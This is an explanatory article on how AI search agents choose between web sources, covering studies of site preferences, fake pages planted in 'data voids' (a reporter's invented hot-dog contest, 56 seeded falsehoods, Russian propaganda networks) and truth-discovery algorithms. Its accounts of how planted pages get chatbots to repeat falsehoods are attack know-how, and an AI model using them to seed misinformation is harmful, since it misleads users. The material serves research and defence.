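In all three areas, every agent preferred some sites and avoided others, and the agents largely agreed on which. In hotel searches, ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. All 12 scored Facebook between 19 and 52 points below the average site. A guesthouse with only a Facebook page might therefore start at a serious disadvantage, although these scores cover everything on Facebook, including posts by people with no connection to the hotel they mention.

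All 12 agents also gave Booking.com a higher score than Marriott's own website, even though Marriott is better placed to know about its hotels. Most of the Marriott scores were too close to average to count as a preference either way. Marriott is also a large chain, and the study provides little evidence about obscure local businesses. The team pooled sites with fewer than 15 matched pairs into a single group instead of rating them individually, so most village guesthouses' own websites would have been in that group if they appeared at all.

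Matched items can still differ in ways that the list of requirements doesn't cover. The team therefore showed 11 of the agents the same saved lists of results with and without site names and web addresses, and compared their choices. Showing the names and addresses raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 agents, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

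In another test, the team paired similar items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped their web addresses, so a Walmart result could become an eBay result. It also replaced site names in the text with "the website" and showed each version in both orders. In all three areas, agents chose an item more often when it had the preferred site's address. In shopping, the difference ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 points for Llama-4-Maverick. For hotels, it ranged from 2.5 to 24 points, and some of the smaller differences could have been due to chance.

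### One requirement fewer

In unequal pairs, one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the agent selected exactly one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one. If the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item only 2% of the time. If neither site was preferred or avoided, the figure was 19%. These are medians across the agents and the three areas.

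The gap between 68% and 2% shows how strongly the choices followed the site, but some of the apparent mistakes may have been sensible. In shopping, most agents avoided YouTube and Reddit. The requirements covered the type of product, its features and its price, but not whether the page sold it. Someone who wants to buy a shirt may be better off with a Walmart listing that leaves one requirement unconfirmed than with a video that mentions all of them.

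In the searches for papers, the agents preferred primary sources. They favored arXiv and the ACL Anthology, which host papers, and avoided Medium and Reddit, where people mostly discuss them. A Medium post might match more of the words in a request for a paper than the paper does, but it wouldn't be what the user asked for.

The label swap shows that the web address affects an agent's choice. But an agent can infer something from the address about the kind of page it will find, so responding to it is not necessarily a mistake. Finding out how often the choice is wrong would require opening the pages and checking which item served the user.

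### How training creates a preference

Song and colleagues also showed how a preference could arise. They trained three models with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely. Each example offered two products, and the better response always selected the one that met an extra requirement. The researchers replaced the products' real sources with invented ones, such as "Kelto" and "Varnis".

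Kelto's name was on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the training examples, depending on the version of the training. The team then tested the models on products that met the same requirements. This table gives the results across the three models, averaged over three pairs of invented names.

| How often the target source had the better product in training | How often models chose it between equal products |
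|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

The models learned to favour Kelto because its name usually accompanied the better product. They did so even though nobody had rewarded them for choosing Kelto and they could have made every correct choice in training by reading the descriptions.

The same method changed the models' preferences for real shops. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of examples, they chose it 18% to 25% of the time. Developers could therefore reduce an unwanted preference by balancing the training examples, if they knew which sources to balance.

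A similar process may have given existing models their preferences, but the experiment provides only indirect evidence of this. Among the 20 sites that each agent saw most often in each area, those with higher preference scores tended to have items that met more of the user's requirements (the correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers). If training data had the same pattern, a model could have learned a useful rule of thumb and then applied it even when the items were equal.

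*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found another sign that later training matters. The researchers tested 12 models by putting different source names on news stories, research papers and products with equivalent content. Two of the models shared the same Llama base version but had different further training, and their preferences differed markedly. The researchers also counted how often news outlets were mentioned together with "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. These counts did not explain how the models ranked the outlets. Fox News had many such mentions and ranked low, while the BBC had few and ranked high.

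This process could put small local websites at a disadvantage even if nobody decided that they are unreliable. If the training examples seldom include a village council website with the right answer, the model has little chance to associate that kind of source with good answers. None of these experiments tested this directly.

### Filling a gap with a reputation

A source's name can have more influence when the page leaves out information the user needs. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart result, reasoning that it was more likely to be cheap enough because of "typical Walmart pricing".

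The team tested this with five models by adding the same suitable price to both products. Every model then chose the preferred shop less often, but the size of the drop varied widely. The rate fell from 88% to 59% for Tulu-3-8B but only from 96% to 94% for Qwen3.5-27B, so the missing price explains little of Qwen's preference.

The guess about Walmart is reasonable if the agent can't look up the price. A research agent usually can, and it should do so before relying on the shop's reputation. On a village page, the missing detail is often the year. An agent that sees "Festival, 5 September" on two sites might assume the better-known one is current, when opening both pages or checking the day of the week could show which one is.

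Telling the models that the web address had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price" changed the results by about one percentage point at most. Results changed more when the models were told that the shop they avoided was usually cheap, which reduced choices of the preferred shop by 7 to 23 points. But that instruction only replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and whoever writes it has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

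Khan and colleagues asked models to choose one article for each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. Hiding the outlets' names or swapping them between articles changed the choices considerably. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

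The models responded better when the team told them what to look for. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-Nano had to choose between Amazon sellers of the same product. It picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. The tasks differ too much to compare precisely, but both studies suggest that telling a model to use a particular fact works better than telling it to be unbiased. For a searching agent, "find out who organises the festival and what they say about this year" is probably a more useful instruction than "do not be influenced by famous websites".

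### When is a source preference reasonable?

An agent needs some preference between sources, because giving the same weight to a civil registry and a random username would ignore useful evidence. That preference should match how often each source is right about the kind of claim in question.

Take again the listings site that is right about 95% of museum opening hours but only 50% of village festival dates. Suppose it disagrees about a museum's closing time with a travel blog that is right 70% of the time, exactly one of them is correct, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the listings site are:

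(0.95 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05) = 8.1 to 1

The agent should therefore side with the listings site, with about 89% confidence. But if the site disagrees with a town hall about a festival date, and the town hall is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 that the site is wrong. (All these figures are invented.) An agent that always preferred the listings site would do well on museums but badly on festivals.

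There is some evidence that models can adjust their choice of source to the topic. In Khan and colleagues' study, models recommending papers for a seminar chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health, but only 19% for papers about computer vision. They chose the electronics shop Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. But these are famous names with well-known specialities. A model has probably never read anything about the reliability of a particular town hall, so it would have to infer that the town hall is the right source from the fact that it organises the event.

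To weigh a source correctly, a model would also have to recognise it under different names. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its full name, but only 53% when shown its account name, @apfactcheck. The organisation is the same, so the gap is hard to explain as a judgment about reliability. A model could similarly pass over a council that posts under an abbreviation, or choose an impostor with a convincing name.

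A preference for one site can also be reasonable at the start of a search and wrong by the end. A site's name is most useful before the agent opens the page, when it may be the best clue to what the page contains. Booking.com's name is a fair reason to open its page about a guesthouse. But if the guesthouse's own website has a notice, dated yesterday, that it has closed for the winter, that notice is much better evidence about tonight than either site's reputation. The agent would be wrong to keep siding with Booking.com because that site is usually right, unless it had reason to think the notice was fake.

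## How can a false page pass for an informed local source?

A notice on a guesthouse's website deserves more trust than Booking.com only if the guesthouse wrote it. Anyone can publish a page that looks like such a notice, and if few others have written about the place, an agent may find nothing that contradicts it. This is the best argument against trusting obscure pages. A false claim about a village festival may be the only answer a search turns up, whereas thousands of accurate pages would contradict a false claim about the Eiffel Tower.

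A topic like the village festival is a data void, meaning so little exists about it online that one new page can dominate the search results. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that sites such as AccuWeather and Yellowpages.com generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing recorded only a few searches for the town in February 2018, and the researchers suspected these were their own. They thought someone could get a new website onto the first page fairly easily.

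The automatic entries would offer little protection against a fake. A page that lists only a town's weather and phone numbers can't contradict an invented festival. When a disaster puts an unknown town in the news, reporters eventually supply the missing information, but most villages never get that coverage.

### A hot-dog contest in South Dakota

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that this event does not exist. Within 24 hours, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude was better at detecting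 false information or slower to pick up the page.

The page had much of what an agent might look for in a local primary source. The author had apparently taken part in the event, was writing on his own site, and gave an exact score. The only obvious warning sign was that he had ranked himself first.

Germain's demonstration was a single stunt, not a controlled study, and he chose a subject that nobody else had written about, so it can't show how often the trick works. A Business Insider reporter, Katie Notopoulos, tried to displace him with a page about a later contest in Paris and failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that she failed mainly because his BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated his story, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, exposing the false story made it harder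 to displace, at least for a while.

When Gizmodo later tried the question, Google's overview no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. But by then several articles had explained the joke, so the topic was no longer a void, and the improvement is weak evidence of how either tool would handle a subject that no journalist has covered. Germain had also invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's overview presented them as real.

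Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" among the practices its spam policies forbid. According to PPC Land, the company made the change on 15 May 2026 and described it as a clarification. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it already enforced these rules. Google can remove a fake page under them, but only if it recognises that the page is fake.

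### Fifty-six invented subjects

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness under controlled conditions. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods on subjects ChatGPT had found little or nothing about, and published one page for each. One page credited an imaginary Professor Benji Nato with finding that red paint makes small aircraft easier to see in haze. The team then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. For the aircraft, they asked why so many small planes at the 2026 Singapore Airshow, a real event, were red.

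The invented page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers. Only 26.8% of the answers that used the content included a warning. When the user sounded sceptical, the tools were slightly less likely to use the page and slightly more likely to warn about it. The user's doubts clearly did not solve the problem, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The 31% combines two very different results. For 41 of the pages, the team either used an established website or asked Google to index a new one, and these pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. The other 15 pages were public, but the team did nothing to help search engines find them, and none succeeded.

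Someone who wants to deceive has a reason to make sure search engines find their page, while a parish clerk announcing a meeting may never think about it. Fakes could therefore be rare among all pages about small places but much more common among the ones an agent finds.

The 31% figure comes entirely from questions that contained the planted term or claim, so it does not apply to ordinary questions. The researchers assumed that somebody had already persuaded the user to look it up. But a traveller who asks about a village festival types the village's name without any persuasion, so a deceiver targeting local questions could skip the hardest step, which is getting the user to search for the planted term.

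### Fake local newspapers

Some fakes pose as the local newspaper. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) names the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", two Russian propaganda sites that chatbots failed to distinguish from real local papers. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In NewsGuard's first audit, in mid-2024, ten leading chatbots repeated false stories linked to a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. Sadeghi (2024) attributed a network of such sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. The New York Times had reported on Dougan's work on its front page a month before, so a warning may have been available to the chatbots.

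Anyone can invent a newspaper name like "Flagstaff Post", and the name may help a false page pass for a local source. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested slightly preferred a newspaper whose name matched the subject's location.

The Pravda network relies on volume. Its roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures, in tens of thousands of articles a week. An agent that recognised the copying would count a story that appears on all 150 sites as one report. In March 2025 NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time.

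Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They collected 416 answers by repeatedly putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Only 5% of the answers supported the disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

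The disagreement is mostly about which questions to ask. Alyukov and colleagues found that the 34 answers in their test that referred to Pravda sites came almost entirely from questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They attributed this to a lack of good information, not to a successful effort to corrupt the models' training. That is reassuring for someone who asks about the war in general, but less so for someone who asks about one village, where good information is normally scarce.

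Four of those 34 answers used the Pravda links to support a false claim. About a third of the rest included the sites among "conflicting reports". A research agent could easily make the same mistake if it assumes that pages that disagree all come from informed sources.

More recent audits cover false news claims in general, not just those from fake local papers. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The figure was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used only ten claims, so part of the change may reflect which claims NewsGuard picked. NewsGuard also sells AI companies corrections to false claims, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

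The latest test, from July 2026, is more encouraging. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots each answered two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, which NewsGuard supplied. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only when all the relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links, but they debunked most of the stories.

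All 15 stories were prominent enough for NewsGuard to investigate. Nobody investigates a false date for a village festival, so an agent asked about the festival would find no fact-check. NPR also cites a working paper that found AI tools are wrong more often where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

### What is hard to fake

Local detail is weak evidence that a page is genuine, because a fake can easily include it too. Anyone can take street names and the name of the church from a map, and a language model can invent a plausible local baker. A confident tone is also easy to produce, and an "about" page with an invented author takes a few minutes to write.

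Current tools may favour features that are just as easy to fake. Guerra and colleagues found that, for a set of difficult benchmark questions, ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve pages with statistics, references and technical terms. It was slightly less likely to retrieve pages with a named author, contact details or a date. These are only correlations, but as Professor Nato's page shows, software can invent statistics as easily as local details such as a village baker.

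Other signs depend on something the page's author does not control, such as a link from an official register. If a government's list of municipalities gives the town hall's web address, a deceiver would have to alter the list or take over the address to impersonate the town hall. In some countries, the address itself can show that a site is official. The United States, for example, reserves .gov for government bodies.

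Another sign that is hard to fake is a long archived history. Web archives keep dated copies of pages, and somebody who starts a fake council website today can't create archived copies from 2019. An old address is weaker evidence than old copies, because a forger can buy an address or take over one that has lapsed. Some of the invented pages in the study by Guerra and colleagues were on a website more than six years old. An agent should therefore check whether the earlier copies show the same council publishing the same sort of thing, such as minutes and bin collection days.

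The third is confirmation through a contact found somewhere other than the suspect page, since the phone number on a fake page will reach whoever made it. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen, and several chatbots repeated the story. Sadeghi recounts that NewsGuard contacted the Danish Defence Command, which replied that it had no such instructor.

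To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of sign with invented numbers, suppose that 50% of genuine town hall websites appear in an official register, but only 1% of fakes do, perhaps because the register still lists an address the council gave up. Suppose also that 80% of genuine sites have an "about" page, compared with 95% of fakes, because people who make fakes want them to look respectable.

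| Sign | Effect on the odds that the site is genuine if present | Effect if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Link from an official register | × 50 | × 0.51 |
| "About" page | × 0.84 | × 4 |

The register link is very strong evidence that a page is genuine, but its absence only halves the odds. A pub or a walking club may not appear in any register that gives web addresses, and its site may be too small for an archive to have saved. An agent that demanded hard-to-fake signs from everyone would reject many honest people, which would be unfair as well as inaccurate.

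Oddly, a site without an "about" page looks more likely to be genuine, and that could be true for a while. But if agents started to rely on this sign, deceivers would delete their "about" pages within hours. They can't add themselves to a government register so quickly, which is the main reason to prefer signs that are hard to fake, even when an easily faked one works.

Signs that are hard to fake establish who runs a site, but a town hall's genuine website may still be out of date. These signs matter most when a notice is surprising because, as the festival calculation showed, even a small chance that such a notice is fake can cancel most of its value as evidence.

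### Why not ignore unknown sites?

An agent could avoid all this by refusing to use any site it doesn't already know. That rule would have excluded Germain's hot-dog page and probably the tour seller's article about the Weldborough hot springs. In both cases, "I found no reliable source" would have been a good answer.

In Jurilovca, however, a rule based on well-known domains could have done harm. Suppose the town hall had posted a notice on its website in August saying there would be no festival. Hardly anyone outside the commune knows that website, so the agent would have ignored it, but it would have accepted the travel agencies' advertisements because they were on social media. An agent that waited for a famous outlet to confirm the facts would have learned them too late to help anyone, since the earliest of the news reports described above appeared on the Sunday afternoon, when the coaches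 had already arrived.

Small sources can also be the only ones that correct a falsehood. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about misinformation whose only rebuttal was in Turkish. An AI chatbot had found and summarised the rebuttal. Caulfield didn't say what sort of site it was on, but a list of trusted sites drawn up by English speakers would probably miss many sources like it.

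The rule would also protect less than it seems to, because established sites carry the same falsehoods. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected search results from January 2024 for 20 themes of Russian propaganda in nine languages. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 supported the theme. A blocklist of known propaganda sites caught only 35% of the 388. Of the 251 it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

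A page can support a theme without publishing a falsehood. One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, which argued that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe rather than Russia. Somebody could hold that view honestly and be right. The coders also disagreed fairly often on themes that called for interpretation. So the 69% isn't a rate of false claims on respectable sites, but it does show that judging a page by its site is a poor substitute for reading it.

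A list of banned sites has similar gaps. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. Golebiewski and boyd had argued in 2018 that removing bad pages from a data void doesn't work unless somebody publishes good ones, because new bad pages can easily take their place. For a village, the town hall usually publishes the good pages, and an agent that ignored unknown sites would never see them.

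A famous site can spread a false claim that no one there believes. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people online falsely linked him to the left-wing Antifa movement. Within hours Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to "Far-Right Media". Search engines cut the headline short, so the results showed "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…" under Newsweek's name. An agent that judged results by their titles and sites would have received the false claim from a source it trusted.

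Deceivers can also use a well-known outlet's name without publishing anything on its site. In NPR's test, Meta AI answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France by citing a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published such a report, but pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Searching the magazine's own website would have been a better check than relying on its reputation.

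## Can software estimate how reliable a source is?

A famous name is a weak guide to whether a particular page is right. How many of the site's past claims proved correct would be a better guide, but working that out requires knowing the right answers, and nobody has checked most small sites. Since the 2000s, computer scientists have tried to get around this with truth discovery, in which software simultaneously estimates which claims are true and which sources are reliable. The software starts with a guess about how reliable each source is, uses it to judge the claims, then uses those judgments to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle.

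### Two estimates that depend on each other

One of the best-known algorithms is TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu described in 2008. It works as follows:

1. Give every site the same trustworthiness, *t* = 0.9.
2. Convert each site's trustworthiness into a score, −ln(1 − *t*).
3. For each value, such as a date for a festival, add up the scores of the sites that give it. Call the total σ.
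4. Raise σ if other sites give a similar value, and lower it if they give a conflicting one.
5. Convert σ into a confidence, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−0.3σ)).
6. Set each site's trustworthiness to the average confidence of the values it gives.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the trustworthiness figures hardly change.

The 0.3 in step 5 holds down the confidence of values that many sites give, in case some of them copied.

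Suppose sites A and B give the same date for a cheese fair and site C gives a different one. A and C also give different dates for a boat race, which B doesn't list, so a vote on that date would be tied. Without step 4, the first pass assigns a confidence of 0.80 to the fair date that A and B share and 0.67 to each of the other dates. A's trustworthiness becomes 0.73 and C's becomes 0.67. In the second pass, A's date for the boat race scores higher than C's, 0.60 to 0.58, because A agreed with B about the fair.

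The two figures add up to more than 1, although the race can't take place on both dates, so they are useful for ranking the dates but not as probabilities. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, pointed out that TruthFinder computes the chance that at least one of a value's sources is right, and ignores the sources that give other values. In their own method, a source counts for its own value and against all the others. A source with accuracy *A* adds this weight to the value it gives:

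weight = ln(*nA* ÷ (1 − *A*))

Here *n* is the number of possible wrong values. The value with the highest total wins, and the totals convert directly into probabilities.

Neither formula would help if B had simply copied its fair date from A. A would then have gained trust by agreeing with itself.

### Shared mistakes

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions two well-known errors that copying had spread across the web, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy of United Airlines. To detect copying, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava relied on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sites will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance.

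For a test on real data, the team assumed that any two sources had a 20% chance of being linked by copying, that a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source, that independently provided values are wrong 20% of the time, and that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer to a question with probability 0.2² ÷ 100 = 0.0004. If one copies the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 400 times as high. The full formula, written as odds, is:

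odds of copying = 0.25 × 1.2^(shared correct values) × 400^(shared wrong values) × 0.2^(different values)

Suppose two listings sites cover the same ten events, give the same correct date for eight and differ on two. The probability that one copied the other is about 4%. If one of the eight shared dates is wrong, that probability rises to 93%.

Much of that jump comes from assuming 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a festival date may have fewer. Two sites that each forgot to update their entry will both show last year's date without copying. With only two likely wrong dates, the shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400, which makes the probability 23%. The researchers recognised that out-of-date values are more common than other errors and offered an extension of the model for such cases.

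The software has no list of wrong values to start from, so it estimates which sources copy, how accurate each source is and which values are true together, in repeated passes. Every pass, including the first, has to allow for copying. Otherwise a source with many copies wins the early votes, its mistakes are treated as true, and the copiers appear to share only correct values.

In the paper's small example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. One source is entirely right. Of the other four, two copied a third and added some mistakes of their own. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Detecting the copying corrects two of these errors, and weighting sources by accuracy corrects the last. If the software estimated accuracy without looking for copying, it would rate the copied source and one of its copiers as the most accurate.

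The test on real data used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops and asked who wrote each book. The team compared the results with the covers of 100 books, counting a missing author or a wrong order as an error:

| Method | Correct author lists out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Accuracy, ignoring copying | 79 |
| Copying, ignoring accuracy | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, with credit for similar values | 89 |

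TruthFinder also got 83. With only 100 books, gaps of a few points are uncertain. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compared twelve truth-discovery methods, also found that having few known answers can bias such comparisons. A vote among only the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most got just 58% right, even though these shops were large, with an average of 460 books each.

Software can also compare the text of articles. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for matching runs of words in 200,000 English-language news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a separate test, the software detected 92% of reprints that the researchers had trimmed as newspapers do, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded.

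The team therefore added a second test, which measures the percentage of names, dates, numbers and quotations in a later article that don't appear in an earlier one. If it is below 40%, the software treats the later article as a copy. The test caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of articles that journalists had written from the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details.

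The test would probably fail in the opposite direction on event listings. Two sites that each phoned the town hall might publish only the village, the festival's name and the date. Neither entry would contain anything new, so the software would treat one as a copy of the other.

Even imperfect copy detection can help a model judge a claim. The researchers inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and asked phi4, a fairly small model, whether each claim was true. Given every report, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. Given only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by exact copying and 14% of those spread by rewording, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

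Counting the groups without judging the claims worked badly in a simulation. One rule accepted any claim that appeared in at least two separate groups. Software that recognises each copy 92% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten copies, and the missed copy looks like a second source. The rule therefore accepted 57% of the false claims, and an attacker could have got more accepted by publishing more copies.

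### Accuracy and popularity

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, applied truth discovery to a large part of the web. It rates a site by the estimated probability that a value on it is correct, so a site isn't penalized for having few facts as long as they are right. This measure of quality does not depend on links, unlike PageRank, which Google's search engine was originally built on. PageRank scores a page highly if many pages link to it, especially high-scoring ones, so it mostly measures popularity.

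The team used 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. The programs misread pages much more often than the pages were wrong, so the model had to estimate whether a page contained a fact before it could mark the page down. In the paper's example, five programs read eight pages about Barack Obama's nationality and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Half of the Kenya readings come from the two worst programs, and after adjusting for this, the model puts the probability of USA at 99.5%. A research agent needs a similar safeguard, because if it misreads the date on a scanned notice, it may attribute the error to the council.

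Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, accuracy and PageRank were almost unrelated. The researchers then checked 100 sites with very high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That count is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all websites score above 0.5, since an ordinary site may well score below it too. Of 15 gossip sites the researchers also examined, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

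This is good evidence that obscure sites can be accurate and popular ones unreliable, which suggests that language models may be wrong to favor popular sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed their answers more for popular sources than for reliable ones, and that newer and larger models did no better. Telling the models to evaluate a source's reliability first helped.

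But the trustworthy sites in Google's sample were obscure only in that they had few links. Each had supplied hundreds to millions of facts, which makes them more like specialist databases than village websites. The researchers could score only 5.6 million of the 26 million sites, because the programs had correctly extracted fewer than five facts from each of the others.

### Questioning each source separately

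Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought a version of truth discovery to RAG. Their system, RA-RAG, begins with a set of test questions. For each question, a language model writes a separate answer from each source's documents, or replies "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and holds a vote in which every source has a weight of 1. A source's estimated reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out every "I don't know". With *N* sources, its weight then becomes:

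*v* = *Nw* − 1

The vote repeats with the new weights until the weights settle, and nobody has to supply the correct answers. When a user asks a question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them.

The team did most of its testing on artificial sources with a known mixture of true and false documents. RA-RAG consistently beat both ordinary RAG and an unweighted vote. For example, two sources that were right 26% and 29% of the time gave November 2018 as the return date of the television series *Shameless*, while one that was right 86% of the time gave November 2017. The unweighted vote chose 2018, and RA-RAG correctly chose 2017.

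With 1,000 sources available, RA-RAG answered 76.8% of questions correctly when it stopped at four sources, compared with 78.0% when it used them all. Stopping at four also reduced the amount of text it processed by 99%. When it chose the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant, accuracy fell to 68.9%. Checking relevance matters for local questions because the most reliable sources in a collection may contain nothing about a particular village.

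The researchers also tested the reliability estimates on three real sources: two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Breaking news account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

These estimates are quite close. But the politicians' claims were prominent enough for the fact-checking site PolitiFact to have investigated them, and the software could check against Google News. It underrated the breaking news account by about eight points because, the researchers explain, there was little to confirm recent posts. A town hall that is the first and only source of a date would have the same disadvantage on almost everything it publishes.

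### Scores for kinds of source

A site without a record of its own may still belong to a category that has one. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested about the simplest way to use this. Their program, from July 2026, multiplies how closely a document matches the question by a reliability prior, which is a figure chosen in advance for each type of source:

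score = similarity × prior

The priors include 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. The researchers assumed these values for health information rather than measuring them.

The test used ten questions and 120 documents. Relevant documents rose from 48% to 72% of the top five results. Relevance meant only that a document matched the topic, so this large gain doesn't show that the results were more accurate. Deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28% of the top five, and for two of the ten questions their share rose.

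With these priors, a local page's ranking depends heavily on its label. A town hall's notice does well if the software labels it "government". If the software labels it "unknown", it has to match the question more than twice as closely as a news article to rank above it. The researchers also let the priors change in response to feedback. After ten questions, the prior for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995, while the prior for unknown sources was still 0.35, because no unknown source had reached the top five, which it had to do before its score could improve.

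*From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that penalizes unfamiliar sites even more. It looks up each site in a published list of trust scores and gives unlisted sites a score of 0. One of its two filters keeps only sites that score at least 0.7, so it treats an unrated parish council's website like the worst site on the list.

### A town hall with no record

A small calculation shows how much the starting figure can matter. Suppose three independent aggregators, each with a reliability of 0.6, list a festival as going ahead, while a notice on an unfamiliar town hall website says it is cancelled. Suppose also that the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, a source's weight in Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's formula becomes ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the source's reliability.

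Each aggregator has a weight of 0.41, for a total of about 1.22. An agent that has no record for the town hall might score it at 0.5, which gives it a weight of 0, so its notice has no effect on the result. If the agent instead starts from a prior of 0.9 for town halls on their own events, the notice has a weight of 2.20 and outweighs the aggregators.

| Assumption | Town hall's weight | Aggregators' total | Chance the festival is off |
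|---|---|---|---|
| Town hall scored 0.5 | 0 | 1.22 | 23% |
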